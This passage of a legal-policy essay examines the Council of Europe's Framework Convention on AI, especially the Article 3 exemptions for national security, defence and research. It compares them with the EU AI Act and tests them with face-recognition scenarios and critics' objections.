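The Act also concentrates its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It lists sensitive areas such as asylum, but Stoyanova explains that a system in one of these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. It can qualify by performing only a "narrow procedural task" or by doing preparatory work for a human assessment. In recruitment, a tool that converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, but one that ranks applicants should not be. The Convention has no such classes, and its general obligations apply to every AI system within its scope. Stoyanova therefore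 rejects the assumption that it must protect people less than the Act does. For systems exempt from the high-risk rules, the EU may need to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, to fulfil its declaration.

### Meneceur's demand for binding law

Meneceur has made no known comment on Article 3(1). Paragraph (b) fits awkwardly with his call for binding law. The state's duty is binding, but a government can try to meet it with a voluntary industry code, and Meneceur argued for regulation because ethics charters were not enough. He might object less than this suggests, since his 2022 chapter discussed companies as partners in the Council of Europe's work.

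The Convention comes closer to meeting his demand in the courts, the field he knows best. Courts are public authorities, so paragraph (a) applies to the software they use, including software that a private contractor runs for them. A government that ratifies the Convention cannot choose other measures for its courts instead of applying the Convention.

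## What is exempt for national security and defence

Governments must apply the Convention to their own use of AI, but Article 3 lets a Party exempt activities that protect its national security. The article also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

### The three exclusions

Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A state may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The exemption is subject to the "understanding" that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions and processes.

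The treaty does not define national security, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report narrows the clause a little. The exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, whoever carries it out, so a company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service can also come under it. The exemption covers only the security purpose. If a government buys a translation system for intelligence work and also uses it on asylum applications, the Convention normally applies to the second use.

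The Convention covers regular police work, including work on threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. The explanatory report does not define the boundary between public and national security, and a terrorist plot, for example, plainly threatens both.

The defence exemption in Article 3(4) is more absolute. It puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the treaty's scope and, unlike Article 3(2), does not mention human rights or democratic institutions. The drafters took the phrase from the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty. They note in the explanatory report that other international law still covers military AI.

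Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention probably covers a company's trial of a face recognition program on passengers in a railway station, but not a trial on paid volunteers in its laboratory.

The research exclusion is also partly temporary. According to the explanatory report, a system that moves beyond research must in principle comply with the Convention, including in how its makers designed and developed it. That makes this the least worrying of the three exclusions, although Amnesty International also objected to it.

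### Face recognition by police, spies and soldiers

Suppose three agencies in a European state that is a Party to the Convention use the same program to compare faces on camera with a list of photographs.

When the police use a face recognition program to find burglary suspects, the Framework Convention applies in full, because the police are a public authority doing ordinary police work. The state must manage the program's risks and have someone independent oversee it, and anyone the program wrongly identifies must be able to complain. These requirements do not forbid the police from using face recognition. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies, in particular its right to respect for private life.

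When the intelligence service uses the program to follow suspected foreign agents, the state need not apply the AI Convention, but the European Convention on Human Rights still applies. Ævarsdóttir explains in her report to the Parliamentary Assembly that any interference with rights must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. She adds that the modernised Convention 108, the data protection treaty, covers data processing for national security, with some exceptions. Outside Europe, the main equivalent is the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also allows restrictions on national security grounds.

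If the army uses the program at a checkpoint in a conflict zone, the AI Convention does not apply, whatever the government would prefer. Ævarsdóttir points out that human rights treaties, including the European Convention, can still cover interference with rights caused by military activities. However, states can suspend some human rights obligations in wartime. The law of armed conflict also applies.

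The cases are harder to separate when agencies work together. Suppose the police camera searches a crowd for burglars and also for people on the intelligence service's watchlist. On a literal reading, the Convention covers the first search but perhaps not the second, although the same camera scans the same faces for both. Assessing the risks of one search separately from the other seems difficult. A cautious government would apply the Convention to the whole system, but another might claim that all of it is exempt.

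Large public events are an obvious place for this overlap. According to La Vie des idées (2025), a French online review, France legalised the algorithmic analysis of surveillance video for the 2024 Paris Olympics and made it part of the country's security apparatus.

### Who decides what counts as national security

In practice, each government decides for itself, at least at first, what counts as national security. It could include the surveillance of a protest movement, and no international body would have the power to overrule it. A state must declare how it will deal with private companies and then report on it, but Ævarsdóttir notes that the security exemption carries no reporting duty, so other Parties might not find out.

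States rejected a wording that would have made the exemption harder to challenge. The draft that the Council of Europe published in December 2023 contained four proposals on national security. One protected a Party's ability to take the measures "that it determines are necessary", which would have left that judgment to the state alone. Without those words, another Party or a national court can at least argue that a particular use of AI has nothing to do with national security.

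But the adopted clause also lacks two limits that the other three proposals contained. They covered only "essential" security interests, and they exempted activities only "if" these complied with international law. Under that wording, a state that spied on people unlawfully would have lost the exemption and breached the AI Convention as well. The adopted text replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", so it is open to argument whether unlawful activities lose the exemption. The explanatory report states that security activities must comply with international law, but not whether those that do not comply are still exempt.

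Critics objected more to a blanket exemption than to special treatment for national security. In their open letter of March 2024, civil society groups wrote that "nothing justifies the unconditional waiving of the safeguards" that usually apply in this field. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions warned that surveillance and data collection against perceived threats could affect freedom of movement, assembly and expression. The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, wanted national security to be a ground for restricting the treaty only if the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Amnesty also wanted clear prohibitions, for instance on face recognition in public places and predictive policing.

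The Parliamentary Assembly took up the main demand. Its opinion, based on Ævarsdóttir's report, proposed deleting Article 3(4) and dealing with security and defence in a single clause. That clause would let a Party "restrict the application of the provisions" of the Convention if AI activities were "necessary" to protect its security or defence interests, complied with international law and respected democratic institutions.

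This would have affected the intelligence service in the example. Its government could probably have justified not telling suspects that a camera had scanned them. It would have had more trouble explaining why nobody independent should check how often the program picks out the wrong person. But the amendment would not have settled who judges what is necessary, and Ævarsdóttir deliberately left out the word "essential". The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with both exclusions unchanged.

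### The case for the exemptions

Defenders of the exemption usually argue that states keep national security to themselves and will not join a treaty that interferes with it. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the treaty's gaps as "the usual exclusions and exemptions necessary to satisfy multiple nations". This is convincing as a description of the politics. All four proposals in the December draft included some exemption, so a treaty without one was never likely.

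It does not explain why the exemption had to be so broad, since three of those proposals were narrower. It is also not a good legal argument. Ævarsdóttir points out that the Council of Europe's powers are not limited on national security, and European states have long accepted that the Strasbourg court can examine what they do in its name.

The concession may not bring in the United States either, since the Global Governance Institute doubts that the US Senate will ratify any major new human rights treaty. European governments also have intelligence services and may have wanted the exemption for themselves.

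A more specific argument for exempting defence is that the Council of Europe's Statute excludes it. This supports Article 3(4) but not Article 3(2), because the Statute's exclusion does not mention national security. Even for defence the argument is not conclusive, because the European Convention on Human Rights was made under the same Statute and can apply to what armies do.

A better reason to leave out weapons is that states are already discussing them elsewhere. In 2023 the Assembly itself said the conference of states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the right place to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. But those talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so they would not provide rules for an army's database of faces.

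Defenders can also point to a similar exclusion in the EU's AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. The word "exclusively" makes the Act's wording narrower than the Convention's "related to", although the explanatory report's treatment of systems with several uses reduces the difference. But the Act goes further by making its exclusion automatic, while the Convention lets a state choose to apply the treaty to its security services.

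The comparison with the EU's AI Act shows that the Convention's exemption is normal among European governments, but does less to justify it. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which gave the EU a legal reason to stay out of it that the Council of Europe did not have. Because both texts exempt national security, an intelligence service in an EU country can run its face recognition program outside both. The Act is fairly permissive even for ordinary policing. La Vie des idées notes that it did not ban face recognition and allows many exceptions for threats to security and public order.

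The best defence of the exemption is that existing human rights duties still apply, so it would be wrong to call it a licence for unlawful surveillance. The Conference of INGOs used the same fact to argue against the exemption. It reasoned that if the AI Convention only applies existing rights to AI, and those rights already bind the security services, it is hard to see why the services need an exemption.

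The Convention probably adds practical duties, such as risk assessment and independent oversight, whose protection people lose under the exemption. Human rights courts mostly deal with complaints after the event, which is little help to people watched in secret. Many countries have parliamentary committees or special judges who supervise their intelligence services, and where this supervision works well, the loss may be small. But the Convention could have required some supervision of AI in countries where it does not.

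### Meneceur on surveillance

Meneceur is not known to have commented on the security exemption. No title listed in the Université de Strasbourg's *CV Yannick Meneceur* mentions surveillance or national security.

Meneceur comes closest to the subject in a general warning from his time at the Council of Europe. He writes in *Are we ready for the digital era?* that turning every part of life into data is leading to a new model of society, with its share of "control and even totalitarianism". He does not discuss intelligence services or armies, and his concrete example is algorithms supervising workers at Amazon. He asks for a political debate about whether an all-digital society is desirable at all, and a clause on national security could not provide that debate.

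Meneceur makes one argument that bears on the exemption. He rejects the common view that technology is neutral and only its uses matter, because he thinks the danger also lies in the structure that the systems create together. Article 3(2) depends entirely on use, so it can exempt a face recognition program used to find a spy even though the Convention covers the same program when it is used to find a burglar. On Meneceur's view, that distinction would miss part of the problem, since the cameras and the database are there in both cases. He might nevertheless give some weight to the reply that existing rights continue to apply. Writing about Covid-19 contact tracing apps, he said that fundamental rights "still protect us from many abuses".
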